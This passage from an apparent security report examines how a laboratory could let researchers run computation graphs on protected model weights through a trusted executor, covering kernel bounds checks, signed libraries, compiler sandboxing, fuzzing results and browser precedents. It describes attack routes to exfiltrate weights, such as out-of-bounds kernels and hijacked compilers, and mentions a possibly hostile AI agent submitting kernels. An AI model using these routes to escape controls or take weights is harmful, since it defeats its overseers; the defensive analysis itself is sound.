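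But with embedded kernels, the executor can no longer enforce permissions on individual weight handles or guarantee that a read-only experiment leaves the stored model unchanged. It also can't trace how an output depends on the weights, because the calculation is inside a node that the checker can't analyze.

Kernels can also exchange data directly between chips, and the TPU node that JAX generates has settings for this called `has_communication` and `collective_id`. Such a kernel could bypass the executor's control over which chips take part in a collective operation. A GPU kernel may also be able to reach main memory that the process has mapped for fast transfers. If the executor keeps anything there that affects its own behaviour, a kernel that overwrites it might take control of the CPU process.

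### The cost of refusing embedded kernels

If the executor refuses kernels from clients, it can still use vendor libraries such as cuBLAS and the fast kernels its own compiler generates. Ordinary matrix multiplication should therefore lose little speed, but two other common calculations could lose much more.

A simple version of attention makes a table with one score for every pair of tokens. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the table for each attention head has about 1.07 billion entries and takes 2.1 GB in 16-bit numbers. The chip writes the scores to memory, reads them for the softmax, writes the probabilities and reads those back, which moves about 8.6 GB in total for each head.

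On an NVIDIA H100, with memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB a second, moving the attention table to and from memory takes at least 2.6 milliseconds per head. With a head size of 128, the multiplications would take about 0.6 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. A hand-written kernel avoids most of the memory traffic by keeping each small piece of the table on the chip until that piece is no longer needed. By this estimate, the simple version could be more than four times slower than the hand-written kernel, although real kernels don't reach peak speed.

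A researcher can recover some of the loss without a kernel by writing a loop that handles 1,024 queries and 1,024 keys at a time. Each piece of the table then takes 2 MB and may stay in the chip's cache. The compiler might also detect the attention pattern and substitute its own fused routine.

The second calculation is the uneven matrix multiplication in a mixture-of-experts model. XLA handles this well on TPUs. JAX's *Experimental pallas-triton lowering of ragged_dot_general on GPU* explains that on GPUs, XLA pads the input to the worst case and masks out the excess. If any of 64 experts might receive every token, the padded version does 64 times as much arithmetic as necessary.

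That JAX change replaces the padding with a Pallas kernel. Its author expected the kernel to be faster in all cases but had not yet tested it on real workloads. In a graph interface, the front end should send a standard operation and the executor should translate it to Pallas. If the front end did the translation, the graph would contain an embedded kernel, which the checker would have to reject.

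The speed of a hand-written kernel also depends heavily on the software that runs it. steeve took a kernel's intermediate code from PyTorch and ran it through XLA on an AMD MI300X, with 256 texts of up to 2,048 tokens and 32 heads of size 128. The kernel took about 5 milliseconds in XLA and roughly 0.65 milliseconds in PyTorch. One suspected cause was that XLA was set for groups of 32 threads, while the AMD chip uses groups of 64.

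This comparison shows that a laboratory can't rely on a kernel's published speed when planning its executor. Both runs used the same hand-written kernel, so the comparison doesn't show how much slower a compiler-generated one would be. A laboratory should run its own common workloads with and without client kernels, then concentrate on the few operations where the difference is large.

### A library of signed kernels

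A laboratory can install a set of kernels in the executor and let graphs call them by name. Researchers get most of the speed, and an attacker can't send new code. The laboratory compiles each kernel from source it has reviewed and signs the result. Signing also fits the SL5 draft's requirement that accelerators check signatures on operator binaries.

Each kernel needs the same rules for sizes and settings as any other permitted custom call. The executor should also calculate the launch grid and row spacing itself, from the shapes it has checked. This would have prevented steeve's kernel from writing beyond the output.

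Tensors that contain positions need a separate check. For the paged-attention kernel, the executor can add an ordinary `clamp` operation that forces every block number into the range 0 to 16,383. This takes very little time because the table has only 32,768 entries. Clamping stops the kernel from accessing memory outside the declared tensors, but if the blocks hold text from several users, the executor also has to check that each user's block numbers refer only to that user's blocks.

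The library will need many versions of some kernels, because a routine that is fast for one chip, number format or head size may be slow or invalid for another. Every version of a popular attention kernel is worth reviewing if hundreds of experiments will use it, but that much review is hard to justify for an idea that a researcher may abandon after an afternoon.

### Templates that accept a small function

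Researchers often want to change only a small part of a standard kernel. PyTorch's FlexAttention lets them do this for attention. Its developers wrote the difficult parts, such as the tiling and the softmax, and the researcher supplies a short function that modifies each score:

```python
def score_mod(score, b, h, q_idx, kv_idx):
    return score - slope[h] * (q_idx - kv_idx)
```

This version lowers the score of tokens further back in the text by an amount that depends on the attention head `h`. The other arguments identify the example in the batch and the positions of the two tokens. A second optional function, `mask_mod`, determines which pairs of tokens to ignore. PyTorch captures these functions as small graphs, inserts them into a Triton template and compiles the result into one kernel.

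With a graph interface, the process could work like this:

1. The front end captures `score_mod` as a small graph and sends it as part of an attention node, much as a `reduce` node contains its own `add`.
2. The checker compares each operation in the small graph with an allowlist of scalar arithmetic. Here it finds a subtraction of positions, a lookup in `slope`, a multiplication and another subtraction.
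3. The checker confirms that `slope` is a declared input, and the executor adds a bounds check to the lookup.
4. The executor inserts the function into its own signed copy of the template, compiles the kernel and runs it.

The graph contains no Triton code, and the researcher never handles a pointer. The laboratory must trust the template and the program that fills it in, but it reviews them only once, whatever functions researchers send.

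An executor would need to change how FlexAttention handles its block mask. FlexAttention builds this mask to skip the parts of the table that the attention mask removes. The block mask includes tensors listing the blocks that each part of the kernel should visit, and an attacker could put false block numbers in them, just as with paged attention. The executor should either build the block mask itself from `mask_mod` or check every number in it. It should also choose the tile sizes and other tuning options.

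Templates are the best option for experiments that fit them. A researcher could try dozens of attention variants in a day without a security review. But someone who wants to replace the softmax with a different method of combining values would need a new template, which the laboratory would have to review as carefully as a new library kernel.

### A kernel language without raw pointers

Pallas looks safer than Triton at first. JAX's *Pallas Design* explains that a Pallas kernel receives references to its declared inputs and outputs and reads or writes them with NumPy-like array syntax. The researcher can't add a number to an address, because the language has no ordinary operation for it.

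This protection doesn't hold at the executor, because JAX turns the kernel into lower-level code on the front end, and an attacker can write that code by hand. JAX's *Fix two subtle issues with kernel lowering* confirms that Mosaic GPU serializes the lowered module for its custom call, so the executor receives that module and not the original Pallas program.

The executor would instead have to accept the kernel while it still contained references and array positions. It would check the kernel's operations against a second allowlist, add any missing bounds checks and generate the low-level code itself. Pallas would need changes for this, partly because much of its translation code is in Python and is designed to run beside the researcher's program.

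References alone also don't guarantee that a position is valid. A kernel could try to read element 5,000 of an array with 1,000 elements, and the compiler might turn that into an ordinary out-of-bounds read. The safe version of the language has to define what happens in this case, such as returning zero.

Kernel languages often let experts insert assembly code, copy data directly between chips or wait for a signal from another copy of the kernel. Triton's intermediate language also has an operation that names a function in an external library and gives the library's path. The checker should refuse all of these.

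If a kernel fills only half of its output, the other half may still contain numbers from an earlier calculation. The executor can set the output to zero before the kernel starts, but this means writing the output twice. The fast memory on the chip can also retain data from the previous kernel, so the executor may have to clear that as well.

A language for writing kernels carried inside the graph would let researchers who invent new kernels change their code and run it again without waiting for approval. It would also add a kernel compiler to the trusted code base.

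### Adding bounds checks to existing code

The executor could accept Triton's intermediate code and make it safer by rewriting every memory access. Triton already lets a load take a mask, a set of true-or-false values that determines which elements to read. In steeve's kernel, this instruction loads a tile of keys:

```mlir
%77 = tt.load %76, %75, %cst_1 : tensor<16x128x!tt.ptr<bf16>>
```

`%76` holds the addresses, `%75` is the mask and `%cst_1` supplies zeros for anything the mask excludes. The offsets from the start of the key tensor are in `%67`. That tensor has 16,384 × 8 × 16 × 128 elements, or 268,435,456, so the executor could rewrite the load as follows:

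```mlir
%size = arith.constant dense<268435456> : tensor<16x128xi32>
%in   = arith.cmpi ult, %67, %size  : tensor<16x128xi32>
%safe = arith.andi %75, %in         : tensor<16x128xi1>
%77   = tt.load %76, %safe, %cst_1  : tensor<16x128x!tt.ptr<bf16>>
```

The comparison treats the offsets as unsigned numbers, which turns a negative offset into a very large one, so a single test catches reads both before and after the tensor. The same change to the kernel's final store would have discarded the writes beyond the output. steeve would have got an incomplete result, but no other tensor would have changed.

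To add these checks, the rewriting program must work out which tensor each address belongs to. This is usually possible in Triton because a kernel starts with one pointer per tensor and adds offsets to that pointer. The program should reject any kernel in which it can't trace a pointer back to a tensor, including one that turns an ordinary number into an address.

Each check adds a comparison and a logical operation for every element loaded. In a kernel that spends most of its time waiting for memory, this extra work may add almost no delay. The delay could be longer if the new masks stop the compiler from combining neighbouring reads into one wide read. A laboratory would have to measure the delay on its own kernels, and could remove a check wherever the compiler can prove that the offset is always in range.

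PTX is harder to rewrite because it treats addresses as ordinary integers. One method is to force every address into a permitted region with two bitwise operations. This is fast, but the region's size must be a power of two, and the region must contain every tensor the kernel may use. The kernel could still read the wrong tensor within that region. To rewrite finished machine code, the executor would first have to disassemble it reliably, so refusing it is simpler.

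### Proving that a kernel stays in bounds

A proof that a kernel's memory accesses stay in bounds can remove the need to check them while the kernel runs. For example, PyTorch's documentation includes a Triton kernel that adds two lists of 16 numbers. Two copies of the kernel run, each handling eight positions, so together they cover positions 0 to 15. A mask also excludes any position at or above `n_elements`, which is 16, so every access falls within a list of 16 numbers.

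The proof depends on how the graph launches the kernel. If an attacker set `n_elements` to 1,000 and ran 125 copies, the same code would read and write far outside the lists. A prover has to check the tensor sizes, the grid and every other argument together, and account for calculations that might overflow.

Automated solvers are good at this kind of problem when each position is a sum of copy numbers multiplied by constants. They can't prove that the paged-attention kernel is safe as written, because its positions come from a table of data. They could prove it if someone added a clamp to the block numbers.

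An AI agent in the untrusted front end could write both the kernel and a proof, and the executor would only need to run a small program that verifies the proof. A false proof would fail verification even if the agent were hostile. This would be especially useful if agents produce many more kernels than people can review.

A proof about Triton code still relies on the Triton compiler to translate the code correctly. It also covers only the stated property, here that the kernel accesses no memory outside its declared tensors, so it does not rule out sabotage or leaks through permitted outputs.

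### Developing on dummy weights

Researchers can do much of their kernel work on machines that have no protected weights, using random tensors or a small public model. When a kernel is ready, they submit its source, and the laboratory reviews it, compiles it and adds it to the signed library.

Tests with random weights can find many speed problems. They are less useful for checking numerical accuracy, since a trained model may produce a few unusually large activations that overflow a number format with few bits. The speed of a mixture-of-experts kernel also depends on how many tokens go to each expert, which random weights may not reproduce. The laboratory could make the tests more realistic by releasing summary statistics from the real model and counting them against the output budget.

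A kernel that passes such tests may still be unsafe to promote, because malicious code could behave normally until it found a particular pattern in its input and then read outside its tensors. Promotion therefore still needs a careful review, a proof or added bounds checks. Dummy weights help mainly because this slow step happens only once, after the researcher has finished experimenting with the kernel's design.

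A laboratory could begin by refusing every client kernel and offering a small signed library with an attention template. It could add a safe kernel language later if many experiments needed one, and run the remaining experiments on dummy weights.

### The SL5 draft's fused-kernel option

Thiergart and colleagues suggest a much stricter option, which is to run only fused kernels verified not to leak data individually or in combination. They compare this with Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's firmware verifies the sequence of tasks and the CPU is not part of the trusted system. The fused-kernel option wouldn't require a laboratory's chip supplier to build new features, but they warn in the draft that it may be more complicated to implement.

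Fusion helps because it hides intermediate results. If one kernel multiplies two matrices, applies a softmax and returns only a loss, a compromised host can't stop after the multiplication and copy the product. A separate matrix-multiplication kernel would allow that. It would also fail a strict leak test if its output went to the client, because of the one-hot trick.

Verifying combinations of kernels is harder than verifying one kernel. With 50 approved kernels, there are about 98 quadrillion possible sequences of ten, so nobody can test them one by one. The laboratory would need a general rule that still held after any number of steps. One possible rule is that every kernel keeps its results in protected memory, except for a few that may release a small output.

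The draft lists as an open question whether each approach is feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability. Inference is probably the easiest, since a service repeats the same calculation for every request. Training also repeats its steps, but it must save intermediate activations for the backward pass, and researchers often change the loss or the optimizer.

Fused kernels suit interpretability research least, because researchers want to see and alter the intermediate results that fusion hides, and they often look in a different place after each experiment. A laboratory could build fused kernels for a few common measurements, such as the average activation of a chosen layer, but each new kind of measurement would need another kernel and another round of verification.

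## Whether the compiler and runtime can withstand a hostile graph

Suppose the executor has closed every escape hatch, including custom calls and embedded kernels, and the checker has rebuilt the graph in its canonical form. The attacker still chooses the operations and their order, settings and shapes, and a large amount of C++ code must process them. C++ doesn't stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory it has reserved, so a mistake in that code can let the attacker take control of the whole process.

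### The code that a graph still reaches

The table lists the parts of the executor that handle something the attacker has chosen. These parts and the operating system make up most of the trusted code base.

| Part | What the attacker influences | Could it run without the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Parser and graph checker | The bytes of the request | Yes |
| Shape inference and optimisation passes | Operations, settings and shapes | Yes |
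| LLVM and the chip vendor's assembler | Low-level code that XLA derives from the graph | Yes |
| Runtime | Memory sizes and the order of steps | No |
| Kernels and vendor libraries such as cuBLAS | Shapes, settings and input values | No |
| Communication library | Size and order of transfers between chips | No |
| Driver and firmware | Code to load and memory to reserve | No |

LLVM, the open-source toolkit that XLA uses to generate machine code, has millions of lines of code. NVIDIA doesn't publish the source of its assembler or of cuBLAS, so a laboratory can't review those without the company's help. Google tests XLA with more than 40,000 unit test definitions, which expand into nearly 200,000 test cases (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026, *XLA from the Trenches*), but serious errors still reach production.

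Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* tells developers to treat models like any other code in a memory-unsafe language, and to follow the project's "rule of 2". Under that rule, a component may combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe language and high privileges. A simple executor would combine all three, because it would feed an attacker's graph to C++ code in a process that holds the weights. Chromium usually removes the privileges with a sandbox, but the code that runs the graph needs access to the weights.

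### What TensorFlow's statement covers

According to TensorFlow's security policy, recommended XLA and JAX compilation "should be safe". This is the most encouraging statement a maintainer has made about hostile graphs, but it doesn't apply well to a trusted executor.

When a user calls `jax.jit`, JAX writes the StableHLO, but an attacker who writes it by hand can combine settings in ways that JAX never would. The executor also has to load its graph from bytes. An engineer in a hurry might do that with `run_hlo_module`, a developer tool for loading and running HLO files. The policy's exception for testing and debugging tools probably covers this tool.

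The policy also treats memory corruption in a TensorFlow operation as a security issue only if someone can exploit it through a benign model of the kind used in production. The maintainers ask anyone who reports such a flaw to demonstrate it on one of Alphabet's published models. They also don't consider one model's ability to bring down a whole server a vulnerability.

A bug that only a hostile graph can trigger may never get a security advisory, so a short list of advisories is weak evidence that the code is safe. Digregorio and colleagues found six flaws in model loaders that had few published vulnerabilities before then.

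### What fuzzing has found

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to find those that make it fail. For an executor, the kind of failure matters more than the number of failures. If the compiler stops with an error, the attacker has wasted some computing time. A wrong result can spoil an experiment. Memory corruption is the most serious failure, because it may let the attacker read other tensors or run their own code.

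Most work on machine-learning compilers has looked for the first two. NNSmith (2023) generates valid neural networks and checks whether the compiled versions give the right answers. IvySyn (2023) looks for memory errors by fuzzing the low-level code behind individual TensorFlow and PyTorch operations.

Newer tools build on both approaches. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) describes OATest, which generates graphs to test the compiler's optimisation passes. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) describes Reprise, which is meant to avoid repeatedly triggering known bugs. *GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on memory errors in GPU kernels.

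| Tool | Software tested | New bugs | Kinds of failure | Confirmed security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSmith (2023) | TVM, TensorRT, ONNX Runtime, PyTorch | 72, with 58 confirmed | Crashes and wrong results | No count |
| IvySyn (2023) | TensorFlow, PyTorch | 61 | Memory and other run-time errors | 39 published advisories |
| OATest (2025) | TVM, ONNX Runtime | 56, with 42 confirmed | 33 of the confirmed bugs in optimisation passes | No count |
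| GPU-Fuzz (2026) | PyTorch, TensorFlow, PaddlePaddle | 13 | 7 memory errors, 6 others | No count |
| Reprise (2026) | TVM, PyTorch, ONNX Runtime | 25, with 19 fixed or acknowledged | 15 crashes, 10 wrong results | No count |
| Google's XLA testing (2026) | XLA for TPUs | 142 fixed, 103 more under review | Mostly wrong results | No count |

A compiler can crash because an internal check stopped it safely or because it wrote to memory it didn't own. These studies generally don't report how many crashes were of the second kind, so "no count" doesn't mean there were no security flaws.

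Some of the bugs are easy to trigger. One of Reprise's crashes comes from asking for the position of the smallest element in a one-element tensor. Most of its bugs were in the code that adapts a graph to particular hardware. This is a problem for an executor, because simplifying the graph format does not simplify that code.

#### Google's tests of XLA

The Google study is the most relevant because it covers the compiler that the executor would most likely use. Cano and colleagues combined generated programs with operations taken from Google's production workloads. They also ran large groups of AI agents that read the compiler's source code, wrote tests aimed at its weak points and drafted fixes.

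The agents tended to look for crashes because they are the easiest failures to spot. They found so many low-severity crashes that the fixes could have overwhelmed the human reviewers, so the team directed the agents towards wrong results that raise no error. The small share of crashes in the final count therefore doesn't show how many an attacker's agents would find.

Wrong results can also have security consequences. One bug affected programs that write a single value into a long array. If the position was an 8-bit number, the compiler's list of positions restarted after 256 entries, so a write to position 5 of a 300-element array also changed position 261. That write stayed inside the array, but compilers calculate memory addresses with the same kind of arithmetic, so a similar error could reach memory outside it. The bugs that Google fixed include an overflow in the positions of nested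 slices.

Cano and colleagues name out-of-bounds transfers between a TPU's memories as one cause of runtime crashes. As with a hostile kernel, however, a transfer that lands in another tensor may cause no error.

Google's tests also leave out some of the graphs an attacker would try first. HLO has rules that its verifier doesn't check. For example, a `reduce` that adds numbers should start from zero, and XLA may give different answers on different hardware if the `reduce` starts from 5. When the agents traced a failure to a broken rule of this kind, they changed the fuzzer to stop producing those graphs. That makes sense for a team trying to fix real compiler bugs, but an attacker can break these rules, so the executor's checker has to enforce them, for instance by accepting only the standard starting value for each kind of `reduce`.

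#### Memory errors in ordinary GPU kernels

Li and colleagues differed from most compiler fuzzers by keeping the operation fixed and varying its settings, such as the stride and padding of a convolution. They wrote 45 rules describing valid settings for 13 groups of operators, used a constraint solver to generate combinations that satisfied the rules, and ran each combination under an NVIDIA tool that detects invalid memory accesses.

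Seven of the 13 bugs were memory errors. Five of those caused no visible failure, so a service without the special tool would have kept running without detecting them.

They also ran NNSmith and GPU-Fuzz against PyTorch for five four-hour sessions each. NNSmith reported about 296 bugs per session and no memory errors, while GPU-Fuzz reported about 26 memory errors. The 26 are presumably repeated triggers of a few underlying faults, since the whole study found seven. Even so, a compiler can pass months of tests for correct answers without being properly tested for memory errors.

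In one case, PyTorch counted the elements in a transposed convolution in 64 bits but stored the count in 32. A stride of 200 and an input 40,000 elements long, which PyTorch accepts as valid settings, made the count too large to fit. PyTorch then launched the kernel with the wrong dimensions, and the kernel wrote outside its memory.

The checker could prevent many overflows of this kind by refusing any tensor with 2³¹ elements or more. This wouldn't catch a kernel that overflows while calculating a larger internal quantity. It would also block models that reach the limit because they stack the weights of all their layers in one tensor, so the laboratory would need exceptions for those.

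On a GPU, such errors can do more than corrupt a number in a tensor. Li and colleagues point out that GPUs don't prevent a program from overwriting its own instructions. An attacker who controls an out-of-bounds write may be able to replace part of the kernel, and so run their own code even though the checker refused embedded kernels.

### WebNN, where strangers already submit graphs

The Web Neural Network API (WebNN) is the closest thing in public use to the proposed executor. It lets a web page describe a neural network as a graph of standard operations, which the browser then compiles and runs on the visitor's hardware. People who write web standards assume that any page may be hostile. The standard is still developing, and Kostiainen (2026) announced an updated version to its working group in January 2026.

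The design has much in common with the graph interface. It has a small set of operations, about 95 by the count in *WebNN Implementation Status &amp; Testing Strategy*, and pages can't supply their own GPU code. According to W3C's *Web Neural Network API* (2023), the browser works out the shape of every tensor when it builds the graph, then checks that the actual data fits those shapes before running the graph. Shared browser tests from web-platform-tests confirm that invalid requests fail, such as a matrix multiplication with an input that has fewer than two dimensions.

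Chrome also separates the page from the code that runs the graph. *IPC Design*, an outline of the architecture, shows the page's process sending the graph to a service process in strictly typed messages. The service passes the work to the operating system's machine-learning libraries and the hardware. Under Chromium's guidelines, a trusted process should control which operations an untrusted model can reach.

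The compiler has to read and transform a graph that the page has designed, which exposes it to attack before the graph runs. The 2023 draft of the standard overlooked this when it claimed that this approach leaves little to attack before execution, since building a graph "only constructs data". It advised browser developers to concentrate on the step that binds the data and runs the graph.

Chrome's record since then is not reassuring:

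| Chrome version with the fix | Published flaws | Chromium's severity rating |
|---|---|---|
| 146, March 2026 | Two heap buffer overflows, an integer overflow and an out-of-bounds access in "WebML" | One critical, three high |
| 147, April 2026 | Two flaws in "WebML", at least one a heap buffer overflow | Both critical |
| 149, June 2026 | Insufficient checking of untrusted input in WebNN | Medium |
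| 150, by July 2026 | A leak of process memory and a heap buffer overflow in WebNN | Both low |

A heap buffer overflow is a write past the end of a block of memory. The March entries come from the Chrome release note that FreeBSD reproduces, and the April entries come from VPN Central's *Chrome 147 fixes two critical bugs that could let attackers run code*. Neither source defines "WebML", but it is very probably Chrome's label for this component, because the group that writes the WebNN standard is called the WebML Working Group.

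According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-3913* (2026), an attacker might be able to exploit the critical March flaw using only a specially written web page. The advisories don't describe the faulty code in enough detail to show whether each error was in building, compiling or running the graph. But nine published flaws in about four months is a lot for a component with a small, fixed operation set and no custom code. Chrome also gets an unusual amount of scrutiny and pays for bug reports, so XLA's shorter public record doesn't show that XLA is safer.

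Chromium rated the June WebNN flaw medium, but Averlon's *CVE-2026-11063* scores it 9.6 out of 10. An attacker would have to take over the process that displays the page before they could use the flaw to escape from Chrome's sandbox. One of the July flaws also requires taking over that process first, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-14087*.

With a graph interface, the attacker has already completed that first step, because the untrusted front end corresponds to the page's process and the design assumes that the attacker controls it. A laboratory should therefore treat such flaws as more serious than their browser ratings indicate.

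#### Beneath the browser's checks

Other web features for graphics and computation show that hostile input can reach the GPU driver. WebGPU lets pages run their own GPU programs, so it exposes more than WebNN does, but both rely on the same drivers. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41157* describes a web page that makes a GPU driver calculate too small a memory size and then write beyond it. Li and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in PyTorch, one layer above the driver.

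Another driver flaw, described in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22165* (2026), makes the driver write to memory it has already released. According to the advisory, this could lead to further attacks on platforms where the process doing the graphics work has system privileges. An executor should therefore run its GPU jobs under an account with as few privileges as the driver allows.

Separating processes helps, but attackers have learned to cross between them. Beer (2023), of Google's Project Zero, analysed a real attack on Apple's Safari browser that moved from the page's process into the GPU process. He took the extra step as a sign that the first sandbox had worked. The attackers got into the GPU process through a basic buffer overflow in unused message-handling code. A laboratory building an executor from XLA should remove the hardware backends, file readers and message types it doesn't need, because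 disabling a feature may leave some of its code reachable.

Weight handles also need care because several jobs may share one stored tensor, and the executor has to count how many are using it before it frees the memory. If an attacker can make that count too low, a later job may read memory that now belongs to someone else. Chromium's *WebGPU Technical Report* describes an audit of similar counts in Chrome. The auditors confirmed that a compromised page process couldn't push a count down indefinitely by repeatedly sending "destroy" messages, and that the counters were too large to overflow.

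### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux has a much longer history of checking a program and then running it somewhere sensitive. Its eBPF feature lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as filtering network traffic. A verifier first examines the possible paths through the program. It tracks the type and possible range of the value in each register, and rejects the program if it might access memory it shouldn't. A compiler then turns the accepted program into machine code.

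The eBPF verifier and compiler in Linux have both failed. CVE-2020-8835 and CVE-2021-3490 were mistakes in how the verifier tracked the ranges of 32-bit values, so it could accept a program that read and wrote kernel memory outside its limits. CVE-2021-29154 was in the compiler, which miscalculated the distance of some jumps, so a program the verifier had accepted could run arbitrary code in the kernel. Many Linux distributions now by default allow only privileged users to load eBPF programs.

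Checking a graph is easier than verifying an eBPF program, because tensor programs in StableHLO have no pointers, and with fixed shapes the checker can calculate every size exactly instead of reasoning about ranges. The compiler bug is more directly relevant. Even a very good checker could miss a bug like that, because it examines the graph, while the machine runs code the compiler generated from it.

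### Compiling in a process without weights

The compiler doesn't need the weights, so the laboratory should run it in a sandbox without them and without network access. The parser, the optimisation passes, LLVM and the vendor's assembler would all run there. If a hostile graph takes over the compiler, the attacker finds nothing worth stealing in that process. This protects against flaws in a large part of the code in the first table.

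The protection ends when compilation does. Suppose a graph exploits a memory error in an optimisation pass:

1. The attacker's code takes control of the compiler process. It can't read any weights or contact the outside world.
2. The process is still expected to return a compiled program. The attacker's code returns one of its own, such as the `peek` kernel from the discussion of embedded kernels, which reads memory outside its input.
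3. The executor receives what looks like an ordinary compiled graph. If it signs its compiler's output automatically, it signs this too.
4. The executor connects the weights and runs the program.

The attacker has now run machine code on the machine that holds the weights, even though the graph contains no custom call or embedded kernel. The separate compiler adds a second step to the attack, but that step doesn't require another bug.

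#### Limiting what a false program can do

How much the attacker gains depends on what the executor accepts from the compiler. A compiled XLA program for a GPU contains both GPU code and instructions for the host processor, which specify the kernels to launch and the library functions to call. If the host instructions arrive as CPU machine code, the attacker controls the process that holds the weights. The executor should accept them only as a simple list of steps, and check that list as strictly as it checked the graph.

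Each compilation should also run in a fresh process. If one compiler process served many users, an attacker could take it over with one graph and wait for a graph from someone with access to a model that the attacker can't use. The cache of compiled programs creates the same risk, so a compiler process should be able to write an entry only for the graph it was given.

The laboratory can also run each compiled program in its own process that holds only the weights the user may compute with. A third, very small program would receive the results and count them against the output budget. A false kernel could then read every weight in its own job, but could only send them out through the same narrow channel as a legitimate graph. The attacker could already compute with those weights, so the exploit would lose much of its benefit.

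This arrangement is only as secure as the driver and operating system that separate the processes. It also requires more memory or time, because when two users need the same large model, their processes must share one copy or the laboratory must store it twice.

### Comparing the compiled program with the graph

Another way to deal with an untrustworthy compiler is to have a separate program prove that the compiled code computes the same thing as the approved graph. Compiler researchers call this translation validation. The tool Alive2 does it for optimisations of LLVM's intermediate code, within set limits on things such as the number of loop iterations.

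An executor that could validate every compilation wouldn't have to trust the compiler. But the validator would need to check every stage from the graph to machine code, and Alive2 covers only one stage in the middle. Machine-learning compilers also reorder additions and skip rounding steps on purpose, so the compiled program often isn't exactly equivalent to the graph. Cano and colleagues describe a case where XLA kept numbers at 32-bit precision although the researcher had asked for 16-bit. The calculation was meant to measure the rounding error, and the compiled version returned zero for all 131,072 elements. A validator that tolerated every change in precision would have accepted the compiled version.

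The executor can instead check only that the compiled code accesses no tensors other than those it was given. This weaker property is easier to prove, and it is enough to stop `peek`. The compiler would have to produce code whose memory accesses are easy to follow, as they usually are in Triton's intermediate code, and a trusted assembler would have to handle the last step of compilation. The check would make each compilation take longer, but it would slow the run itself only if it had to insert bounds checks.

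Testing takes even less effort. Google's isolation tool runs a compiled operation on a TPU and compares the result with that of an unoptimised version on the same chip. If they differ, it checks them against a slower reference program on the CPU. A laboratory could do this with random inputs on a machine without weights. This would catch many accidental errors but, like tests of kernels on dummy weights, it could miss hostile code that is triggered only by a particular input.

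Compiling the graph twice and comparing the outputs has a similar weakness, because the same graph would exploit the same bug both times. It would be harder to exploit two different compilers with one graph, but their outputs would never match byte for byte.

### An interpreter with fixed kernels

The executor could use an interpreter instead of a compiler. The interpreter would read the checked graph one operation at a time and call a signed kernel for each. For `mean_loss`, it would call the matrix-multiplication kernel, then the exponential kernel, and so on to the final division. The attacker's graph would never reach LLVM or the assembler, and the executor would generate no new machine code beside the weights. This would also satisfy the SL5 draft's signing rule without the need to sign compiled output, although composition attacks would remain possible.

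The interpreter could be small enough for people to review line by line, and a laboratory could write it in a memory-safe language. Ordinary PyTorch already works much like an interpreter unless someone calls `torch.compile`, so researchers are used to that speed.

The overhead comes from moving data between kernels that a compiler would have merged. In `mean_loss`, the table of scores takes up 128,000 bytes. After the matrix multiplication, separate kernels would read or write a table of that size 13 times, moving about 1.66 million bytes. A single merged kernel could read the scores and the correct answers once each, moving 256,000 bytes. Including the matrix multiplication, the interpreter would move about 56% more data than the merged version.

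The penalty would be much larger for long chains of simple operations than for models dominated by large matrix multiplications. The laboratory could reduce it by adding a few signed kernels for common combinations, such as attention and softmax.

Fixed kernels aren't automatically safe, however. GPU-Fuzz found memory errors in kernels that ship with PyTorch and TensorFlow, using only unusual sizes and settings. Each kernel in the interpreter's library would need strict limits on sizes and settings, plus fuzzing like that of Li and colleagues. Their tool covered 13 groups of operators, and writing the rules took two people about a month. Covering all of StableHLO would probably take months, which is feasible for a laboratory with weights to protect.

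An interpreter must also make the checks that a compiler would have made. TensorFlow's eager mode, which runs operations one by one, doesn't execute the checks in the framework's shape inference code. Under the policy, this is acceptable because anyone who controls the model can run code anyway, but that reasoning doesn't apply in an executor.

### Formally verified rewrites

Optimising compilers improve a graph by applying rewrite rules, such as removing two consecutive transpositions. TensorRight, which Arora and colleagues presented in 2025, proves such rules correct for tensors of any size and any number of dimensions. They restated rules from XLA's algebraic simplifier in a small language they designed and gave the resulting proof tasks to an automated solver, which proved 115 of 175 rules in full generality.

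The proofs are done once, in advance, so they add no time to an experiment. If the laboratory switched off the unproved rules, some graphs would run more slowly, and the laboratory would have to measure by how much.

For secrecy, verified rewrites help less than the other measures. The proof covers a restatement of the rule, so XLA's C++ version could still contain a mistake or a memory error. The rules also belong to only one layer of the compiler, the one that simplifies and rewrites HLO, which had 25% of the bugs in Google's study. The lowest layer, which turns operations into instructions for the chip, had 43%. Those shares partly reflect where the agents looked, but even a perfect set of rewrite rules would probably leave most of the bugs.

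A compiler verified from end to end would be far stronger. Researchers have built one for C, and Cano and colleagues cite recent work on verified code generation with the Lean proof assistant. A verified compiler for tensor programs could start with a simple design, few optimisations and support for only one type of chip. It would probably be slower than XLA at first, but it could be faster than an interpreter by merging simple operations.

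### Attackers with unpublished exploits

Teams far smaller than the SL5 draft's adversary break heavily tested software. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a security team that combined five vulnerabilities to get through Chrome's defences, including its GPU process. The team worked part-time for three months, and AI tools did a large share of the work. XLA is open source, so an attacker can privately search it for vulnerabilities with the same kind of agents that Google used, and need only send the laboratory the graph that works.

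Patching won't keep up with an attacker like that. Chrome Releases' *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists 230 security fixes in one September update, including fixes for critical memory errors in the browser's graphics code. Vendors can also be slow. The Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Google Chrome SwiftShader Out-Of-Bound Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) disclosed a way to run code in Chrome's GPU process, and still labelled it a zero-day ten months after the first report.

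A laboratory facing such an adversary should assume that some graph can take over its compiler and that another can corrupt memory on the accelerator. An executor that runs XLA in the same process as the weights would then fail completely. If the compiler is separate, each job has its own process, and a small program guards the results, the attacker would also need a flaw in the driver or the operating system to get past the output budget. Using an interpreter instead removes the compiler as a target, but the kernels, the runtime and the driver remain.

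Even the weak version is an improvement on running research code beside the weights, where an attacker needs no exploit. Attacks through graphs also leave evidence, because the executor can keep a copy of every graph it receives and a failed exploit will often crash something. If a compiler process crashes on a graph that no ordinary front end would have produced, the laboratory should suspend the access of the user who submitted it and investigate.

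## Limiting what the results reveal about the weights
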